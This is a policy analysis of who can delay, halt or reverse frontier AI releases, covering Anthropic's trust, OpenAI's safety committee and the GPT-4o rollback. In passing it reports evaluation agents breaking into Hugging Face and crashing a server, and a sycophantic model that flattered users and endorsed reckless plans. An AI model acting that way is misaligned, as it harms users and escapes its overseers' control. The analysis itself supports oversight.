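Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has had a second way to influence these decisions, which is to require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers, who must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted version of the report and assess both its reasoning and the company's decisions about what to withhold from the public.

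External review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so. This is a sensible way to decide whether the requirement applies, because management cannot avoid it by disagreeing with the trust.

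The other half of the test has no such protection. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

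Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But they leave it unclear whether the next Risk Report will cover a highly capable model, and so whether an outside review will be required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted August 2026 report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

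An external review does not stop a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to work toward having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but it does not yet require this. The directors and trustees may therefore have to vote on a marginal-risk case without an independent opinion of it.

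Reviews can still lead to changes. METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February 2026 report in May. It issued an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated version anticipated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not used its own power on the August report, and would like it to do so at least next time. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, so the trust's right matters most if the company ever stops voluntarily inviting reviewers.

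### Who approves releases at other developers

Other large developers also leave the decision with management, though they organize it differently. Under the framework Google DeepMind published in February 2025, a model that reaches a critical level of capability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body judges its safety case adequate. The framework lists several internal councils that may review the company's response, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Approval may therefore now be needed before release, when a model can already do damage, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

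Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates. Staff send them test results and a recommendation on deployment. Microsoft's board oversees the system as part of its general supervision of the company but does not vote on models. Meta's framework, from the same month, also leaves the decision to senior leaders. It says Meta will not release a model it assesses as high risk until it has reduced the risk, but senior leaders judge whether that has happened.

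xAI's August 2025 framework does not require a board or named committee to approve a release. It describes tests, safeguards and the appointment of "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. At OpenAI, a staff group advises management on whether safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of directors can halt a release.

A committee offers some protection that a single executive does not, because several people must be persuaded and one may object. But senior staff who all report to the same chief executive are less independent than directors, even if they understand the model better. Requiring approval from both a technical committee and the board could combine knowledge with independence, but the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not require this.

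### What the European Union asks of boards

European rules have not changed this division of labor much. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, which it calls systemic risks. A company can give this task to a committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. Other people must be responsible for managing the risks day to day and for checking that the safeguards work.

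The Code also allows a developer to proceed with a model only if the developer has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The board does not have to make that determination, so a company can comply by having an executive approve each release while a committee of directors supervises the process. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

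The arrangement resembles what company law already expects of directors, but it also requires someone to be named as responsible for oversight, which makes it harder for a board to claim that AI safety was nobody's job. Directors still cannot refuse a particular model unless the company's own rules let them.

### Should an outside board's decisions be binding?

A company that wants approval from people who are neither managers nor directors can set up a separate body. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined how to build one that reduces risks from AI. They treated whether its decisions should bind the company as a separate design choice, alongside its responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources.

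A company can ignore a board's advice when it is inconvenient, which is when the advice is most likely to matter. But management will be reluctant to give binding power to outsiders who may lack technical knowledge and do not bear the cost of a delay, and it may limit what they can decide. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on the company's social networks, has both binding and advisory powers. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, while its recommendations on broader policy are only advice.

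Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of Taser-equipped drones. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project.

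## What can OpenAI's safety committee stop?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors, can halt a model's release even when the company's safety rules would allow it. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI don't give directors such broad power. OpenAI arrived at this arrangement gradually, setting out the directors' role in releases five times between December 2023 and October 2025, in documents with very different legal force.

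| Date | Instrument | What the directors could do | If they did nothing | Who could enforce or remove the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, a company policy | The board could reverse a decision | Management's decision stood | The board could enforce it; management could change the policy unless the board overruled it |
| May 2024 | Board decision creating the committee | The committee could make recommendations to the board | Management's decision stood | The board |
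| September 2024 | Written consent of the nonprofit's board | The committee, with the full board, could delay a release | The release went ahead, unless management waited for the committee's review | The board |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, second version | The committee could review a decision and the board could reverse it | Management's decision stood | As in December 2023 |
| October 2025 | Agreements with two attorneys general, and a planned contract between the nonprofit and the company | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Unclear, because the text describes both an approval right and a power to halt | California's attorney general can go to court; the nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority after giving notice |

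### From reversal to delay

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework a month after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned. The framework (OpenAI, 2023) made the chief executive, or someone the chief executive had picked, the default decision-maker, but the board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The policy set no deadline for doing so, so the board could in principle act before or after a launch. The directors were supposed to receive a monthly report on catastrophic risks from staff, as well as the documents behind management's decisions, without having to ask.

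In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman could therefore help write the board's advice on decisions he would make as chief executive. The committee had no power of its own over a launch. It could hardly have had any with employees as members, because under Delaware law only a committee of directors can exercise the board's powers.

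By September 2024 Altman had left the committee. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

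Those five words could mean that either the committee or the board can order a delay, or that both must agree. Under the first reading, the committee's four directors could hold up a launch on their own. Under the second, they need the support of a board on which Altman has a vote. The answer should be in the written consent that gave the committee its authority, which the nonprofit's board dated one day before the announcement. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish that document.

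### How the Preparedness Framework works

The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before OpenAI deploys a new frontier model, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts, before it decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI can't deploy a High model without safeguards, which staff describe in a second report. The group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during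 development too, and the halt described earlier lasts until OpenAI has specified them.

The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive can also decide without the group. Management appoints the group's members and chair. Under the 2023 text, management was supposed to consult the board on those appointments, but the 2025 text no longer includes this. If it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the group decides, so a question like the one over GPT-4 Turbo is settled inside the company.

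The committee has an oversight role, with "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and require reports from management. The wording on reversal is almost unchanged since 2023 and still gives that power to the board, not the committee. There is no longer a monthly report to the directors.

The 2025 framework describes less authority for the committee than OpenAI had announced seven months earlier. The committee presumably kept its power to delay releases, because management cannot use a policy to cancel authority that the board has granted. But the framework includes no step at which a launch team must wait for the committee.

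The framework also has an exception for marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm this, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not give directors a vote on marginal-risk arguments, though OpenAI's directors could still intervene.

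### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and in September 2025 they wrote to the board after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They warned that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The following month, both conditionally agreed not to object to a revised plan.

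One condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This makes the committee's remit much wider than the Preparedness Framework's. The committee could stop a chatbot that damaged its users' mental health, for example, even if the chatbot crossed none of the framework's thresholds. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter gave mental health as an example of the committee's concerns and said that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

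OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General describes the safety committee's power both as an "effective approval right", to be set out in the planned contract, and as a power to halt releases. If the committee says nothing, a model stays unreleased under an approval right but can launch under a power to halt, which is a veto.

Some evidence suggests that releases do wait for the committee. Under the agreement, the approval right will be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and Kolter referred in 2026 testimony to the committee's "final review" of models. But in its 2024 update OpenAI promised the committee briefings only on "major" releases, so a model that management considered minor might launch without any review. The contract should specify which releases need approval and what counts as a safety and security matter, but OpenAI had not published it as of September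 2026.

It is also unclear whether "halting the release" includes withdrawing a model that people already use. The committee's power to require safeguards is not limited to launches, and the committee oversees development as well as deployment. It could therefore argue that it may order changes to a model in use, or to how staff test one that has not been released.

California's attorney general has no vote on releases, but he can demand information. Directors on the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year, or more often if needed. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a material cut in its own special voting rights, or moving either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine such a transaction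 at the nonprofit's expense. He is also entitled to a copy of the unpublished contract and any material amendment to it.

OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. The Delaware Department of Justice says she also represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

Either official would have a strong complaint if OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its orders. They would find it much harder to act if the committee approved a dangerous model, because OpenAI promised that the committee would have the authority to halt releases, but not that the committee would use that authority in any particular case.

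### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. When the restructuring closed, it held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. It controls the company through a special class of shares, not through the size of that stake. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's.

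In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had added two directors in July and seated each on both boards. The agreements set a deadline of late October, a year after the restructuring, for having a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to have met that deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the safety committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. With his appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

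If the three other members have stayed on the committee, it now has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano could not halt a release without the vote of at least one of those directors.

The overlap between the boards would matter less if all the directors followed the rules for safety decisions. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when making these decisions, so a person on both boards has the same duty to each. Directors who serve on both must also take annual training on their duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

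As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about AI safety. But if management told none of the directors about a failed test, he would not learn of it this way. The committee can also require reports from management, which covers some of this gap, but its members have to know what to ask for.

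### Whether the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

He was more open under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He described the two formal requests and the informal delays mentioned earlier, and said the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority. Both formal requests came before the delays to Astra that OpenAI announced in August and September, so the Astra delays were separate decisions.

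The testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings, but not which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed before they launched. Kolter spoke of requests when talking to O'Brien and in court, whereas the agreements allow the committee to *require* measures. Requests have the same effect as orders if nobody refuses them, but no public case shows what happens when management badly wants to launch and the committee says no.

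### How strong is the veto?

The committee's veto is arguably strong because its wording is broad. The committee does not have to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's directors may not weigh lost profits against its decision. A state official can take OpenAI to court over the agreement. The committee has also caused delays, which its chair says management accepted.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, partly because of the power to halt a release. It still considered the outcome contrary to the charity's mission.

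The choice of Christiano also counts against the idea that OpenAI wants a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He named slowing development as one way developers could respond.

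Skeptics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers against the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the agreements were announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay has since weakened that argument, though the requests are modest evidence of independence.

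A better argument is that the committee lacks resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants. Musk's lawyer used the late hiring to argue that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict did not depend on whether the safety committee had enough staff.

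Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organization. This description is odd because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

The Foundation could fix the staffing problem. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Most of that board's members are also company directors, but if they supported the committee, it would have a good claim to, for example, ten engineers to check the company's test results.

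Some committee members may also have reasons to avoid a confrontation. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the Foundation's board in early September. A delay could hurt these directors' businesses, though such ties don't prove that anyone would vote for an unsafe launch.

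The events of summer 2026 are the most serious evidence against the committee, or at least against the flow of information to it. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff had several chances to stop the tests. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity by the software agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

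The committee had authority over development as well as releases, so it could probably have ordered a halt. But the directors would have had to act on their own initiative, and that power is of little use if they learn of the danger only after the attack.

OpenAI designated Astra as having Critical cyber capabilities before it had updated its Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for that level. It paused many training and evaluation jobs and announced measures such as isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising standards it should have written in advance. The safety committee could have insisted that the company finish the new standards first, but OpenAI has not disclosed what part the committee played.

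Directors may also have become less likely to hear bad news. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they had before. The three have an interest in how others see their dismissal, so their account needs some caution. But if they are right, the committee will have more trouble learning of problems that management has missed or played down.

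The evidence suggests that the committee has a strong veto over major models that come to it for final review, and a much weaker one over internal testing. The Foundation's board can change this power after giving notice, so it is less permanent than its place in a state agreement implies. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

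Outside experts may now give the committee some of the information it lacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. If the assessors can take their findings directly to the committee, its members will no longer depend entirely on the managers whose releases they review.

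## What do powers to delay or reverse a release achieve?

A board or a company can delay a release for a fixed time, for a renewable period, or until a condition is met. This choice affects whether the extra time leads to repairs or only to more tests.

### Three kinds of delay

A fixed delay gives staff or outside reviewers time for tests they have already planned, and customers know when to expect the model. The first weeks of testing usually find the most faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that each week finds a third of the faults still hidden. Two weeks would find 56% of them and six weeks 91%, but a seventh week would add only 3 percentage points. However, the delay ends on the set date even if nobody has repaired the faults.

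A conditional delay lasts until the repairs are done. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed one for the whole industry. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Other developers would be told of the discovery and pause related work too, so the careful developer would lose less ground. Elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, draw a similar distinction for models that do AI research. A "lag" keeps each new model out of research for a set number of months, while a "freeze" keeps out any model above a chosen level of capability. However, nobody knows when a conditional delay will end, and a vague condition can lead to disputes over whether the company has met it.

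A renewable delay lets the board reconsider as evidence comes in, though the launch may go ahead if nobody renews the delay in time. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, apparently without a board vote. In February it published only the smallest version, citing the risk of misuse, and promised to revisit the decision in six months. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. At each stage, OpenAI could see how people had used the previous version. But in August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, so for the last three months OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

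All three kinds cost money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises boards to have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to cash and executive pay. Directors will find it very hard to order a delay that would cause a financial crisis, whatever their formal powers.

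### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. On June 10, Altman said the model, expected that month, would come later in the summer because researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On July 11, less than a week before the new launch date, OpenAI postponed it indefinitely for safety tests. OpenAI published the weights on August 5 under the name gpt-oss.

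The second postponement was conditional and lasted 25 days. Altman announced both postponements as the company's decisions. Kolter testified about delays without naming the models, so the safety committee may have had a part in the second, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Before publication, OpenAI's staff trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. Even then, it did not reach the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. Outside experts reviewed the method. OpenAI did not say how much of this work took place during the extra weeks, so it is hard to know what the delay achieved. The test was well suited to published weights because OpenAI could not have fixed other people's copies later. The delay also gave competitors an opening. On the day Altman announced the delay, the Chinese developer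 Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. A six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Some news reports confused these delays. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week pause in releasing the latest model.

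Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic itself judges whether the progress is satisfactory.

Amodei gave two main reasons for the pause in pretraining, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, which the company took "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities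 so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

The security concern helps explain why Anthropic delayed training and not just release. Thieves can copy a model's weights before launch, and the company cannot get them back. Delaying training postpones that risk because there are not yet any weights to steal.

Management appears to have made these decisions. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the pretraining delay, and the company's policy gives the board and the trust no vote on ordinary decisions of this kind.

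Outsiders have trouble telling how much a delay changes a company's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Directors could find out by asking for the training schedule from before the announcement.

Anthropic's share price is not much help in measuring the cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News, but the rise may have had little to do with how much investors expected the delay to cost. Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

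### How much time the delays gain

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its competitors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its median estimate was two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

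The estimate comes from the group's own modeling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic is delaying a pretraining run without stopping research and development. This probably accounts for most of the difference. During the six weeks, researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models, and the later run can use what they learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

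Anthropic's other new measure is shorter but may have more effect. In what it calls an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a developer kept this rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

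Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model, so their result is not independent confirmation. The delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to each new generation of AI models. But research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

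Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, that even this would postpone the automation of white-collar work by only about three and a half to five months. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was wholly inadequate and that developers need to stop.

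A delay can still reduce risk without postponing dangerous capabilities by much, if the company uses the time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, running at full speed led to catastrophe 75% of the time. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced this to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

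These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody knows. But they suggest that directors asked to approve a delay should find out which people and how much computing power will move to safety work. Nolan reports that more than 100 Anthropic employees were moving from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Those moves may matter more than the two or three days.

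### What a company can undo

After launch, the remedies depend on who runs the model. A developer that runs the model itself can withdraw it, restrict what people do with it, or replace it with an older version. None of these undoes what the model has already produced. If a criminal has used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal still knows about the flaw after the model is withdrawn.

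Restricting access is often the quickest and least disruptive remedy. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on February 7, 2023, and some of them soon drew it into hostile or disturbing exchanges. Long conversations seemed to confuse the model, so Microsoft's management limited each one to five questions on February 17 and began to relax the limit within days. A board that can only reverse a release may have to choose between withdrawing it entirely and doing nothing, so its power is more useful if it can also impose limits of this kind.

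Restoring an older version keeps the service running, but the company must still have that version and enough hardware to run it. The older version may also lack safeguards that the newer one had.

Reversing a release achieves much less once the model's weights have been published. On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights and posted them elsewhere, as the license allowed. The takedown formally reversed the release, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

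Restricting a release to chosen users does not help much if they receive the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked them online about a week later, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 shows what a reversal can achieve under favorable conditions. OpenAI began sending out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes endorsed their doubts, anger or reckless plans.

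By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of the exposure therefore lasted four days. OpenAI took about two of those days to recognize the fault and one to roll back fully.

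Management made the decision, and a board probably could not have acted faster. Most directors would have learned of the problem from the news or from users' complaints. Requiring a board vote before a rollback might have prolonged the exposure. A board's right to reverse a release should therefore add to management's power to withdraw a model, so that either can act alone.

The board might have done more before the launch. In its May 2 account of the episode, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. Management went ahead with the launch. It later called that decision wrong and promised to let behavior problems block future launches even when the measured results were good.

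A power to delay would have helped only if the directors had heard about the testers' doubts and taken them seriously. That seems unlikely because the update was routine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI reversed the withdrawal of a model after many users objected. It had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu when it launched GPT-5 on August 7. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others had become attached to it. On August 8, Altman said that paying subscribers could keep using it, and within a week it was back in the menu for all of them. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It had announced the date about two weeks earlier, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the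 model on a given day.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it considered the model dangerous, so it lost little by bringing it back when users objected. A board that withdrew a model for safety reasons would face the same objections and have to resist them. The users most attached to a model might include the people it was harming. Lawsuits filed later in 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had fostered emotional dependence and encouraged suicidal users. The claims were not limited to the April update, so reversing that update may not have fixed the whole problem.

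### When a reversal right is useful

A right to reverse a release is most useful when harm builds up gradually, people can see it, and the company controls every copy of the model. The April update met all three conditions, but other releases meet only some.

| Release | What a reversal can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An update to a hosted chatbot | Use of the new version, often within days | Effects on people who have already used it |
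| A hosted model inside customers' products | Use of the model, if the contracts allow prompt withdrawal | Broken products and possible claims for compensation |
| A hosted model that could help someone cause mass deaths | Further requests | Instructions it has already given |
| Published weights | Official downloads and support | Every copy, and every model that people have built from one |

For the third kind of release, a right to withdraw the model later is a poor substitute for enough testing before launch. The company can switch off the model at any time, but a single conversation could already have given an attacker what they need, and the company may not learn of it until the attack.

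If a model's weights have been published, reversing the release right after launch achieves almost nothing. It can stop the company from adding features or promoting the model, and it might persuade some law-abiding businesses to switch to another model. But it won't stop the people most likely to misuse the model, who have no reason to give it up.

Customer contracts make reversal harder but not impossible. Businesses need time to test a replacement, so developers usually promise notice before they retire a model. For example, Anthropic's developer documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. If such a promise had no exception for safety, a board that ordered an immediate withdrawal would put the company in breach of it. Directors might then hesitate, or allow two more months of use. Sharma advises business customers to negotiate for notice when promised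 protections change, and for a way out of the contract. A developer's board should make sure before launch that the same contracts let the company suspend a model immediately for safety reasons, because customers have little reason to agree to this once they depend on the model.

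## What is a right to be notified worth?

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to stop ChatGPT, but at least some of them did not know it was about to launch. Helen Toner, then a director, learned of the November 30, 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to her deposition in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which the jury heard in May 2026. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said (Lopatto, *The Verge*, 2026). Toner took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. She testified that they were routinely not informed of major developments (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026).

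Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Neither witness is neutral, since Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

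OpenAI's side has disputed the importance of the episode more than the facts. Toner first described it publicly on a podcast in May 2024. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project and used GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. They did not say that anyone had told the board. Altman said he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but declined to answer her point by point.

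Taylor and Summers had a fair point that ChatGPT was built on an old model. It added a chat window and some further training, so a rule requiring notice of every new model would not have covered it. But the chat window let ordinary people use the model, and a million of them signed up within five days. A rule requiring notice of new products for the general public would have covered the launch.

The directors might well have done nothing with a week's notice. OpenAI expected a modest response, so a memo to the board would probably have described a minor experiment. Still, the directors could have asked what the company would do if the experiment became popular, or how competitors might react. When Toner saw the screenshots, the board could still have ordered OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, because it ran on the company's own servers. But that would not have undone the effect on competitors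 such as Google, whose management declared a "code red" within weeks.

Three of the directors, including Altman, worked for OpenAI and would have known about the launch. So a company could claim that members of its board were aware of a release that the outside directors had never heard of. A notice rule should require notice to every director, or at least to every director who is not an employee.

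Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect the company's records for purposes connected with their role. This helps a director who already suspects something, but management does not have to volunteer its launch plans.

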